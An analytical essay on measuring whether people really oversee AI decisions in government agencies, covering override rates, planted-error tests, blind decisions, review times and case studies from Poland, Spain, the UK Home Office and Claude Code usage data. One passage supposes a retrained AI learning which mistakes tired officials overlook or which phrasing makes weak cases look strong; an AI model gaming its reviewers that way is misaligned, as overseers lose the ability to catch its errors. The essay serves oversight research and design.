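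Interviews and self-reports would miss the kind of loss that *Gradual Disempowerment* warns of, where each step looks sensible to the person taking it. An official who gets home at five because AI drafts her letters may sincerely say that it has given her more control over her work, and her colleagues may all agree, while the agency stops hiring. The adoption figure adds information that the interviews lack because it tracks how much of the work people still do.

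The AI share is more useful than the objection suggests. Although a high share cannot show that AI governs an agency in practice, a low share can come close to ruling it out, because AI cannot settle most of an agency's consequential decisions if it has no part in most of them at any stage. This works only if the count includes early stages and undeclared uses. For example, AI might draft only 5% of an agency's decisions but select which cases anyone looks at, or staff might paste files into a chatbot without reporting it. If someone has checked for both and the share is still low, there is little reason to spend money on the slower tests.

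Inspectors can at least use a high share to decide where to look. In the second scenario of the worked example, they would look at the 900 terminations that AI decided, and could start by asking how many had gone to an official and how many of those the official had changed.

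## How often human approvers overturn what AI proposes

Suppose 600 of those 900 terminations went to an official before they took effect, and she changed 18 of them. Her override rate is 18 out of 600, or 3%. The other 300 never reached anyone who could refuse them, so they don't belong in the denominator. If the agency included them, it would report 2%, which mixes up how often she changes the decisions she reviews with how often the agency bypasses her.

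The override rate, the share of drafts that the approver rejects or materially changes, is probably the easiest of the seven indicators to collect, since case-handling software can log whether an official accepted a draft. A high rate is fairly good evidence that someone is exercising judgement, but a low rate is poor evidence that nobody is.

### What to count

Outright rejections are easier to count than edits. Suppose an official handles 1,000 drafts. She rejects 12, changes the outcome, the amount or the date in another 38, and rewords 250 more. Her override rate is 1.2%, 5% or 30%, depending on which changes the agency counts. The 5% fits the definition best, if a "material" change is one that makes a difference to the recipient: how much money they get, when they have to reply, or on what grounds they could appeal. Replacing "commence" with "start" shows that the official opened the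 letter, but it doesn't change the decision. Counting only rejections would miss an official who never refuses a draft but routinely halves the penalties.

Stakes matter for the override rate, as they did for the AI share. Suppose the official also reviewed all 10,000 renewals the AI handled in the running example and changed 500. Her pooled override rate is then 518 out of 10,600, or 4.9%, which is higher than her 3% on terminations and depends almost entirely on the renewals. If each termination again counts 100 times as much as a renewal, the weighted rate is 2,300 out of 70,000, or 3.3%. Here too, readers would learn more from separate figures for renewals and terminations.

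Reversals on appeal are useful mainly because they give a rough ceiling on the share of wrong drafts the official catches. Suppose 60 of the 582 people whose terminations she signed unchanged go to a tribunal, and 24 win. That is 40% of the appeals heard, but only 4% of the terminations she signed unchanged. If all 18 of her own changes were correct and all 24 reversals corrected errors visible in the file, she saw at least 42 wrong drafts and caught 18, or 43%. The true figure is probably lower, since some people who wrongly lost a benefit never appeal.

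That ceiling is reliable only if its assumptions hold. Some claimants win on new evidence that the official couldn't have considered. Nobody appeals against a benefit granted by mistake, so appeals don't show how well she catches errors in the claimant's favour. The results may also arrive a year or more after the decision. If the tribunal relies on a similar AI system, its rulings aren't an independent check.

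### One rate, opposite situations

Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, meaning the proportion of its recommendations that are wrong. Let $d$ be the detection rate, the proportion of wrong recommendations that the approver catches and overturns, and let $f$ be the proportion of good recommendations that she overturns by mistake. Wrong recommendations that she overturns make up $e \cdot d$ of the total, and good ones that she overturns make up $(1-e) \cdot f$. The override rate $r$ is the sum:

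$$r = e \cdot d + (1-e) \cdot f.$$

The agency can observe $r$. It usually knows none of the other three, and very different combinations of them produce the same result.

| AI's error rate ($e$) | Errors caught ($d$) | Good drafts overturned ($f$) | Override rate ($r$) | Wrong letters sent per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 100% | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 3% | 20% | 0% | 0.6% | 240 |
| 20% | 3% | 0% | 0.6% | 1,940 |
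| 20% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2,036 |

In the top row, the AI is nearly perfect and the approver catches every mistake. In the row with a 20% error rate and a 3% detection rate, the AI is poor, the approver is hardly looking, and almost a fifth of the letters are still wrong after review. In the bottom row, the approver overturns 60 of 10,000 letters at random without reading any, and 48 of those were right before she changed them. The override rate is the same in each case, so a minister who knew only that rate could not tell which of these agencies was hers.

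Measuring either the AI's error rate or the share of its errors that approvers catch puts a limit on the other. Suppose a separate team reassesses a random sample of cases without seeing the drafts and finds that the AI is wrong 20% of the time. With an override rate of 0.6%, the approvers catch at most 3% of the errors, because $d$ can be at most $r/e$. If the agency instead knows that its approvers catch half of all errors, the AI's error rate is at most 1.2%.

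Trends in the override rate have the same problem. In an earlier example, the rate fell from 12% to 3% over three years. That could happen whether the share of letters that went out wrong fell or rose. If approvers caught 80% of errors throughout and the AI's error rate fell from 15% to 3.75%, the share of wrong letters fell from 3% to 0.75%. But if the AI's error rate stayed at 15% and approvers went from catching 80% of errors to catching 20%, the share of wrong letters rose from 3% to 12%.

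A high overturn rate is easier to interpret than a low one. An official who materially changes 15% of drafts is at least not approving everything she receives, though she may be making the decisions worse. The rate becomes harder to interpret once managers set a target for it. If approvers must overturn 5% of drafts and the AI is wrong in only 1%, then even those who catch every error have to spoil about 4% of the good drafts to meet the target.

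This assumes that drafts are either right or wrong. Many public decisions leave room for judgement, and two officials might reasonably set different penalties in the same case. For those decisions, $e$ is better read as the proportion of drafts that the responsible official would have decided differently had she known all the facts.

### Superiors who rarely intervene

Economists and political scientists encountered this problem long before anyone raised it about AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior overrules her subordinate only if she has learned the facts and disagrees with him, so her approval could mean either that she agrees or that she doesn't know the facts.

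Suppose a superior learns the facts with probability $p$ and wants what her subordinate proposes with probability $c$. If the two are independent, and she overrules him only when she knows the facts and disagrees, she overrules $p(1-c)$ of his proposals. A superior who is informed 80% of the time and agrees with 95% of proposals overrules 4% of them. A superior who is informed only 5% of the time, and would agree with 20% of proposals if she understood them, also overrules 4%. The rate is the same even though the first superior's subordinate usually does what she wants, while the second has handed the choice to someone she would usually disagree with and will seldom find out.

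Weingast and Moran (1983) made a similar point about legislatures in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, a study of the US Federal Trade Commission. They argued that a Congress in full control of an agency would rarely need to intervene, because an agency that depends on a committee for its budget has good reason to give the committee what it wants without being told. Many observers had concluded that Congress had lost control of agencies because it seldom held searching hearings on them or punished them openly. Weingast and Moran looked at outcomes instead, and found that the kinds of case the commission pursued shifted with the preferences of the senators who oversaw it. The same approach works for AI. Counting interventions cannot show the steering response, which is whether outcomes change when the people in charge want something different.

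In *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937), the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this mechanism the rule of anticipated reactions. People who expect a superior to object adjust their proposals beforehand, so a feared superior seldom has to object. A junior lawyer who has twice seen a partner strike out speculative claims stops drafting them. The partner's override rate drops to zero, though she still influences the drafts as much as before.

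If a developer retrains an AI system on the drafts that officials accepted and rejected, its proposals will move towards what officials accept, and the override rate will fall. This may mean that control is working well, because the drafts now reflect officials' preferences. It may also mean that control is failing, because officials sometimes accept proposals that are wrong. The system could learn which mistakes a tired official overlooks, or which phrasing makes a weak case look strong.

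An agency could test whether officials agree with the AI's drafts or merely accept them by asking officials to decide a random sample of cases before seeing the draft. Suppose acceptance rises from 88% to 97% over two years. If agreement between the drafts and these blind decisions rises by about as much, the system has probably come to match what officials want. If blind agreement stays at 85%, officials are accepting drafts they wouldn't have written. The comparison becomes less reliable over time, since officials who have read thousands of AI drafts may start to adopt the same reasoning.

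### Polish job centres

Staff at Poland's public job centres could reject the group that software chose for an unemployed person, but they accepted it in 99.4% of cases, an override rate of 0.6%. *Time to Question if We Should*, by Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, traces the acceptance figure to a 2015 report. In 2014 the government had reformed the public employment service, which ran job centres in almost 350 towns and cities. The software scored 24 facts and answers about each person and put them in one of three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Around 30% were put in a group that included people with chronic illness, disability or addiction, and local centres offered them little.

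This was a simple scoring formula, not a modern AI system, but the clerks were in the same position as an official with an AI draft. According to later research that Delobelle and colleagues cite, clerks accepted profiles even when they knew them to be wrong. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, gives two reasons: clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Clerks who thought this badly of the tool are unlikely to have agreed with it 99.4% of the time.

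The Polish case also shows that $d$, the detection rate in the equation, has two parts: noticing an error and acting on it. If clerks noticed 60% of the wrong profiles but refused only one in twenty of those, $d$ would be 3%, the same as if they had noticed only 3% and refused them all. Training helps clerks who don't notice errors, but it does little for those who are afraid to correct the errors they see, particularly when, as in Poland, the system records each time a clerk overrules it.

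Clerks could also influence the outcome without refusing it. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that many clerks let the computer decide, while others treated the profile as one part of a wider diagnosis, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person hoped for. One interview question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers, and the clerk chose which one matched what the person had said. A clerk who knew the scoring could pick the answer that led to the better group and then accept the result, which the records would show as another acceptance. So the 0.6% figure may understate how much clerks decided, though nobody seems to know by how much. An agency could look for this by checking whether staff often change their entries after seeing a result, or whether unusually many people score just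 past a boundary between groups.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the scheme in the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government then proposed to abolish the system by December 2019, and Delobelle and colleagues say its use ended in 2019 at the latest. Although the software had in effect sorted most of the country's registered unemployed, ordinary institutions got rid of it within about five years. It would have been a mistake to treat the acceptance rate as proof of de facto AI rule, because people could still reverse the arrangement.

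### Spanish police

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a man reported for violence against his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer fills in a form about the assault, the man and the woman, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how the police protect her. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the software's risk level in 95% of cases.

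Spain's override rate of 5% covers disagreements in only one direction. In the version of VioGén in force until 2024, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, as Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain in a poster. (They also note that VioGén used classical statistics, not AI.) Suppose 10% of scores are too low, 10% are too high, and officers notice half of each. They raise the low scores they notice, which gives an override rate of 5%, but they can't correct the high ones. Dividing that 5% by the total error rate of 20% would suggest that officers notice a quarter of the errors, when they actually notice half. There is a good reason for the rule, since a score that is too low can leave a woman unprotected, while one that is too high mostly takes up police time. But it means that Spain's rate is not comparable with one from a system where people can change scores in both directions.

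The 95% figure is old and describes software that has since been replaced. Its successor, VioGén-2, was introduced in October 2024, according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy. Under the Ministry of the Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), in effect since the end of June 2025, the software automatically assigns one of four risk levels (low, medium, high or extreme). Officers may still raise the level but not lower it, and only when they see signs of danger that the form doesn't capture. The same rule applies to follow-up assessments, which are due within 72 hours at the extreme level and within 30 days at the medium level. No acceptance rate for VioGén-2 appears to be public.

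Even if a new override rate were published, it would be difficult to compare with the old one, because in 2019 the police added a second calculation, for the risk of a lethal attack, which could raise the score automatically. AlgorithmWatch reports that the number of high-risk cases then almost doubled. If the software makes increases that officers used to make by hand, the override rate will fall even if officers are as careful as before.

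Officers can also disagree with the assessed level without leaving an override on record. Under the 2025 rules, they can complete the first assessment as often as necessary until the file goes to court, for up to 72 hours, and only the final version enters the file. This improves the assessment by letting them replace "don't know" answers as they learn more. But an officer who thinks the level is wrong could also change an answer to raise it or even lower it.

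The score's accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the 95% of cases in which officers left it unchanged. A 2017 study by the team that runs VioGén measured how well the score separated men who attacked again from men who didn't. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, the results ranged from 0.658 to 0.8, which is useful but well short of perfect. However, a forecast can turn out wrong even if a reviewer couldn't have spotted a mistake that day. For predictions, $e$ should therefore include only the scores that a well-informed officer would have changed at the time.

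A score that one official accepts can also influence another official's decision. In 2018 a woman in Castellón reported threats by her husband, and the police assessment rated the risk as low. A judge refused to stop him from seeing their two children, partly because of that assessment, and seven months later he killed the children. An override rate would count the police officer's acceptance of the score but not the judge's reliance on it.

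### When refusing takes more work

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC, which recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes what the campaign group learned about it after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the information regulator. Training materials mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. Officials have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

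Requiring officials to explain each rejection could lead them to reject fewer recommendations. Suppose an official has eight minutes for each case, enough for 60 cases in an eight-hour day, and explaining a rejection takes another fifteen. If she rejects 10% of the recommendations, she will finish about 50 cases instead of 60, and if her manager judges her by cases closed, she will look slow compared with her colleagues. She may still reject the recommendations that are plainly wrong, but she is more likely to let through the ones she merely doubts, and those may include many of the errors.

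The longer window for changing a rejection also affects the count. An official under pressure has more time to turn a rejection into an acceptance than the reverse, so the rejection rate may be lower at the end of the month than on the day she decides. If she first rejects 40 of 1,000 recommendations and later accepts 10 of them under pressure, the agency will report either 4% or 3%, and only the 4% reflects what she thought when she read the cases. Logging both the first and final responses takes almost no extra work.

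It is reasonable to ask officials to explain rejections, because some have worse judgement than the software or dislike a particular nationality, and a written reason gives a supervisor something to check. This would reduce $f$, the mistaken rejections. But the same argument supports asking for a reason when officials accept a recommendation to deport somebody. The Home Office could test the effect by requiring a short reason for both answers in a random half of cases. If officials rejected more recommendations in that half, part of the usual acceptance rate would be due to the design of the form rather than the quality of the advice.

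The Home Office has consistently answered requests for more detail by saying that migrants could use it to submit false information and get a favourable decision. Privacy International calls this illogical, because knowing what kinds of recommendation a tool makes doesn't reveal how it arrives at them. The Home Office's argument has some force against publishing the scoring rules but very little against publishing an override rate, since no migrant could improve a false claim by learning that officials reject, say, 2% of recommendations. Privacy International gives no figure for how often officials reject them, so the tool's design is evidence of pressure to accept recommendations, but not of how much effect that pressure has.

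### Why experienced users of coding agents approve more and interrupt more

Override rates suit cases where a person accepts or rejects a finished recommendation. AI agents that carry out long series of actions don't fit this pattern well, and the best data on how people supervise them come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action, but they could choose to approve everything automatically.

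Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users also went from interrupting Claude in 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. If automatic approval means giving up control and interruption means exercising it, experienced users seem to do more of both.

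People change how they supervise as they gain experience. A beginner who gives Claude ten tasks of 20 steps each might read all 200 requests and refuse six, or 3%. She doesn't need to interrupt any turns because she can refuse a bad step before it runs. An experienced user might let all 200 steps run automatically, watch the results, and interrupt once when the tests start failing. He has interrupted 10% of his turns, but he has no rejection rate because Claude never asked for his approval. As users move from the first style to the second, automatic approvals and interruptions both rise, and anyone who tracked only rejected requests would think human intervention was disappearing.

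Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. That is plausible, though the company sells the product and acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings push beginners towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions probably also differ from those who gave up after 20. Also, only some interruptions are corrections. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrected something, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to carry on alone. If these proportions hold for experienced users, they supplied context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

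Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more informative because they cover results as well as interventions. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Fewer interventions alone could mean better work or less careful supervision. The higher success rate makes better work the more likely explanation, although Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded.

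People were less involved in more complex tasks. In data from outside customers, 87% of Claude's actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both numbers are upper bounds, since the method sometimes registered human involvement where there was none.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it asks which of two approaches to take and the user picks one, a person has made a decision that the override rate doesn't count. Similarly, if a benefits system drafts 900 letters and passes the 100 hardest cases to an official without a recommendation, she may rarely change the 900 because she has already dealt with the difficult cases. An agency should count these referrals separately. Otherwise it can't distinguish a system that refers its hard cases from one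 whose mistakes nobody catches.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an individual action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. It also said that an automated check would replace the requests by default on most of the company's subscriptions. The same users overrode the same system 3% or 39% of the time, depending on whether they were reviewing actions or plans. Most individual actions are probably harmless, while a plan still lets the user choose a direction. An agency that wants its officials' judgement to count might therefore do better to show them the plan for a group of cases than to have them sign every letter.

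This style of supervision may not work in government. A developer can test code by running it, but an official has no equivalent test for a letter that stops someone's disability benefit, and checking the letter may take as much expertise as writing it. By the time an official notices a mistake, the claimant may have missed a rent payment.

### How often people overturn other people

Whether an override rate of 0.6% or 5% is low depends partly on how often people overturn recommendations from other people. American federal courts are a reasonable comparison. A district judge can refer a motion to a magistrate judge, who ranks lower, studies the arguments and recommends a ruling. If a party objects, the district judge must consider the disputed points afresh. In the year to September 2019, magistrate judges made 16,200 recommendations on motions that could decide a claim in ordinary civil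 cases, and more than 25,000 in cases brought by prisoners, according to judiciary figures cited by JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' articles.

IP/DE's *Another Bite at the Apple* (2022), a post on a Delaware patent law blog, counted the 2021 rulings on objections in that state's federal patent cases. Judges upheld 8 of 56 objections, or 14.3%. The JD Supra article covered civil cases filed in 2019 in Norfolk and Newport News, Virginia, excluding prisoner and social security cases. Of the 14 recommendations it found, 10 drew an objection, and the judge rejected all nine objections decided by the time of the article. With so few rulings, nine rejections in a row would occur about one time in four even if the true success rate were 14%.

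Both figures describe objections, but an override rate is the share of all recommendations that are overturned. If 10 in 14 recommendations draw an objection, judges uphold 14% of the objections, and they adopt every undisputed recommendation, they would overturn about 10% of all recommendations. This is only a rough guess because it combines figures from two courts that may have little in common, but it is about 17 times the Polish rate.

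The comparison is unfair to AI in some ways. A losing party pays a lawyer to find the weakest point in the recommendation and show it to the judge. The Polish clerk had nobody to do this for her, and the unemployed had no right under the profiling law to challenge the computer's result. Contested motions are also harder than most benefit claims, so judges have more to disagree with. Part of the gap may therefore come from the objections rather than from the judges' greater diligence. An agency could show claimants the AI's draft and let them object before an official signs it. This would probably raise the override rate and would certainly make it more informative.

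A rate of 10% also doesn't mean that the senior judges keep all the influence. *The Emerging Authority of Magistrate Judges within US District Courts* (Boyd, George and Yoon, 2022) finds that courts give magistrate judges meaningful discretion, which affects the substance of outcomes as well as procedure, and that the amount varies widely even within a district. All 14 of the Virginia recommendations came from cases before a single district judge, so what looked like the court's habit was that judge's. An agency's average could similarly hide one careful official among twenty who sign everything.

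A better baseline would come from the agency's own files. Before the agency bought the AI system, supervisors presumably checked drafts by junior staff. If they materially changed 8% of those drafts and now change 1% of the AI's on similar claims, either the AI writes better drafts or supervisors trust it too much. The agency could mix the AI's drafts with those of junior staff and remove the names, so that supervisors don't know the source. If they then change more of the AI's drafts than before, they had approved some of its earlier drafts out of deference. The agency would need to know beforehand which drafts are wrong to find out how many of those supervisors catch.

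## Tests of whether approvers are really checking

A planted-error test, which mixes known wrong drafts in among real ones, can measure the detection rate that the override rate hides.

Krueger's *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends sending overseers examples they should flag and checking whether they do. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information in its *Human review* guidance as one way to ensure that reviewers' input is meaningful.

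At the benefits agency, the test would have four steps.

1. Choose realistic errors. A small team takes closed cases with a settled answer and alters something: it applies last year's income limit, say, or removes a hospital letter. The AI then writes a new draft from the altered file, so that the wording fits the wrong conclusion.
2. Insert the drafts unannounced. They arrive in the ordinary queue, under the ordinary time pressure. Officials know that the agency runs such tests, but not when.
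3. Stop the drafts before they take effect. If an official signs one, the software holds the letter back and tells her it was a test.
4. Count the errors caught. An official catches a planted error if she rejects the draft because of it or corrects it. Rewording the letter doesn't count.

If one draft in 100 contains a planted error, an official who handles 400 drafts a day sees four of them, and a team of 20 sees 200 in two and a half days. That is enough to estimate the team's catch rate but not each member's, because each member has seen only ten. An official who catches half of all errors in the long run would catch three or fewer out of ten about one time in six.

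### What six catches in 200 would show

Suppose the approvers catch 6 of the 200 planted errors, a detection rate of 3%. Their override rate on ordinary drafts is 0.6%, and for now assume that every ordinary draft they overturned really was wrong. The override rate is then simply the AI's error rate times the detection rate, so

$$e = \frac{r}{d} = \frac{0.006}{0.03} = 20\%.$$

One draft in five would be wrong, but this estimate is rough because it depends on only six catches. The table shows how the range would narrow if the agency planted more errors and approvers kept catching 3% of them. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that treat the override rate as exact, which is reasonable if it comes from many thousands of drafts.

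| Errors planted | Errors caught | Detection rate | Implied AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6 | 1.1% to 6.4% | 9% to 54% |
| 800 | 24 | 1.9% to 4.4% | 14% to 31% |
| 3,200 | 96 | 2.4% to 3.7% | 16% to 25% |

Even the results in the first row rule out the explanation that approvers rarely intervene because the AI is rarely wrong. The precision of these estimates depends mostly on how many planted errors approvers catch. If they had caught 100 of the 200, the detection rate would be between 43% and 57%, and the AI's error rate between about 1% and 1.4%. An agency could therefore start with 200 planted errors and add more only if approvers catch very few.

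The estimate also assumes that every draft approvers overturned was wrong. An independent panel can test this by rereading only the overturned drafts. Suppose approvers overturned 60 of 10,000 drafts and the panel finds that half of those 60 were right. Justified overrides then make up only 0.3% of drafts, and the implied error rate drops from 20% to 10%.

The test is also useful when approvers do well. Azevedo's *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper supported mainly by simulations, describes a problem he calls masking. In his example, an AI gets about 67% of its outputs right and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors, so 90% of the final results are right. A manager who sees only the 90% may credit the AI with the reviewer's corrections and give it more freedom. If the manager then removes the reviewer, a third of the results will be wrong.

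### Threat images at airports

Airport security has long used planted errors to test screeners. In threat image projection, software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, then gives the screener feedback on her answer. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports under EU rules, a screener who finds too few of the projected threats must take remedial training and pass a test before going back to work.

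Screeners found 88% of the projected threats at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, but some of the images were easy to recognise as fakes. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600. After correcting for oversampling of missed threats, the researchers found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats shown among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats shown in a bag.

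A screener who learns to spot fakes can score well and still miss real weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The settings differ, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the 88%, but it is a reason not to treat a high score on projected images as proof of security.

Officials might also recognise planted benefit letters, perhaps from old dates or because the claimant never telephones. The agency can check by showing a few officials a mixture of real and planted drafts and asking them to pick out the planted ones. If they do no better than guessing, the planted drafts are realistic enough. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends projected threats as a model for keeping overseers of automated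 decisions alert.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues that the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

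If this carries over to reading drafts, approvers will become worse at catching errors as the AI improves. The number of wrong letters could still fall. With Wolfe's figures, approvers would miss 350 errors in 10,000 drafts if half the drafts were wrong, but only 30 if 1% were. But the agency would rely more on the AI, and its officials would be a weaker safeguard if the AI suddenly got worse.

The low-prevalence effect may be smaller for officials than for people in a laboratory. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on road hazards in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback on their accuracy. Most officials never find out whether a letter they signed was correct.

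The test can change how well people check. If the AI is wrong in one draft out of 100 and the agency adds nine planted errors for every 100 ordinary drafts, officials will meet errors nearly ten times as often as before. The measured detection rate will partly reflect alertness that the test created. An agency that wants to know how officials normally perform should plant errors rarely, while one that wants to keep them alert could plant errors permanently, as airports do.

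*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planting targets helps people find rare ones. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 trials that all contained a T and gave feedback on those, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms.

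In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. Those who saw only one of the letters in the planted trials got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students inspected about as many items as before but looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, which may explain the improvement. An official whose tests always contain wrong sums may likewise learn to check the sums and skim everything else, so the agency should keep changing the kinds of error it plants.

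### Errors that nobody thought to plant

A commenter on Krueger's post objects that planted examples mostly cover failures somebody expected. Experiments on software suggest this problem is serious, although they tested automated checks, not people. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examines a system that decides whether to release an AI's answers to questions about a database. The researchers planted eight kinds of error. The system withheld every planted error of four kinds and 70% to 90% of the other four kinds, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI had produced by itself.

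If planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, the measured detection rate will be too high, and the AI error rate estimated from it will be too low. Suppose approvers catch 3% of planted errors but only 1.5% of real ones. With the same override rate of 0.6%, the estimated AI error rate would be 20%, but the true rate would be 40%.

Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information from a paper. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI in legal work, points out that nothing in a document shows what it leaves out, so a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work.

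An official with 72 seconds per letter might notice that a sum is wrong, but she won't notice that a hospital report is missing unless she opens the file. The agency should therefore plant omissions too, and report the results for them separately. It can also base some planted errors on past mistakes that claimants exposed on appeal. Nobody has to invent these, but they leave out errors that no claimant challenged.

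### Blind decisions and random assignment

Blind decisions, which the official makes before seeing the AI's draft, can also show whether she tells good advice from bad. She records her decision, reads the draft, and then makes a final decision. An independent panel later judges the cases where she and the AI disagreed. EDPS suggests asking for a prior decision in work that isn't urgent to detect automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

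Suppose an official and the AI disagree in 100 cases, and the panel finds that the AI was right in 60 and the official in 40. If she switches to the AI's answer in 57 of the 60 and 36 of the 40, she accepts good advice 95% of the time and bad advice 90% of the time, so she barely distinguishes between them. A colleague who switches in 48 of the 60 (80%) and 8 of the 40 (20%) is using her own judgement. But the colleague also rejects good advice 12 times, a mistake that a planted-error test wouldn't reveal.

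Blind decisions are slow, since the official has to read the whole file, and they probably make her look more independent than she usually is. Someone who has just spent twenty minutes forming an opinion will defend it more firmly than someone who starts from a finished draft. The test can therefore show that an official is able to disagree with the AI, but it is weaker evidence of how often she does so on a normal day.

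Random assignment shows how far the AI changes decisions overall. The agency uses a lottery to send some cases to officials who see AI drafts and others to officials who work without them. The two groups of cases should be alike apart from chance, so a clear difference in outcomes comes from the AI or from how people use it. (The officials should be assigned at random too, or the agency may only learn that its stricter staff prefer AI.)

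Suppose officials without AI stop the benefit in 10% of cases and those with AI stop it in 16%, while the AI's drafts propose stopping it in 16.5%. The AI has raised the rate by 6 of a possible 6.5 percentage points, or 92% of the way from what officials would have done alone to what the AI proposed. About 1,000 cases in each group would be enough to distinguish a six-point difference from chance.

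The 92% measures the AI's influence and doesn't show that the decisions were wrong, since the AI may have noticed changes in claimants' income that officials used to miss. To find out which decisions were better, a panel has to reread a sample from both groups without knowing which cases involved AI. Until it does, the agency knows only that its stricter policy came from the software and not from a minister's order.

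### Review time

The easiest test uses records the agency probably already has. Suppose a typical letter is 300 words long and the file behind it is 4,500 words. At 240 words a minute, the official needs 20 minutes to read both. In 72 seconds she can read only 288 words, so she can't finish the letter.

Review time can only show that an official did not read a file. A long review doesn't prove that she read it, because she may have left the letter open while she made coffee, and she will certainly learn to do this if her manager penalises fast approvals. A fast approval may also follow a proper check, since experienced staff may know which two pages matter. It therefore makes sense to set separate minimum times for the letter, the key documents and the whole file, and to report how many approvals fall below each.

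A record of which documents the official opened would be more informative than the number of minutes spent on the review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts that each contained one wrong figure and limited how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught no errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. The experiment is not direct evidence about people, but it shows that a partial check can catch a fair number of errors if the reviewer knows where to look.

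It also shows when a full check is worth the time. The researchers told the AI reviewer that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. Checking every line of a draft takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time only if more than 4.5% of drafts are wrong. At the benefits agency, fully checking 100 letters would take about 33 hours. If each wrong letter also takes 10 hours to put right, the checks would save up to 200 hours when 20% of drafts are wrong, but only 10 hours when 1% are.

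Fast approval can therefore be a reasonable choice if the AI is that accurate. The agency needs a planted-error test, or an independent review of the drafts, to know whether it is. Also, 10 hours of staff time may be a poor measure of the harm a wrong letter does to someone who can't pay the rent.

### Experiments on automation bias

Laboratory experiments that give people wrong AI advice are, in effect, planted-error tests. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case summaries. They chose less accurately when wrong advice came with a limited but easily understood explanation, so an agency can't assume that explanations will make its approvers more critical.

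A more recent study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some saw AI recommendations and others did not. One of the AIs was designed to reduce bias and the other was not. According to EDPS, the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They apparently rejected both kinds equally readily, so simple deference to AI doesn't explain the result. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

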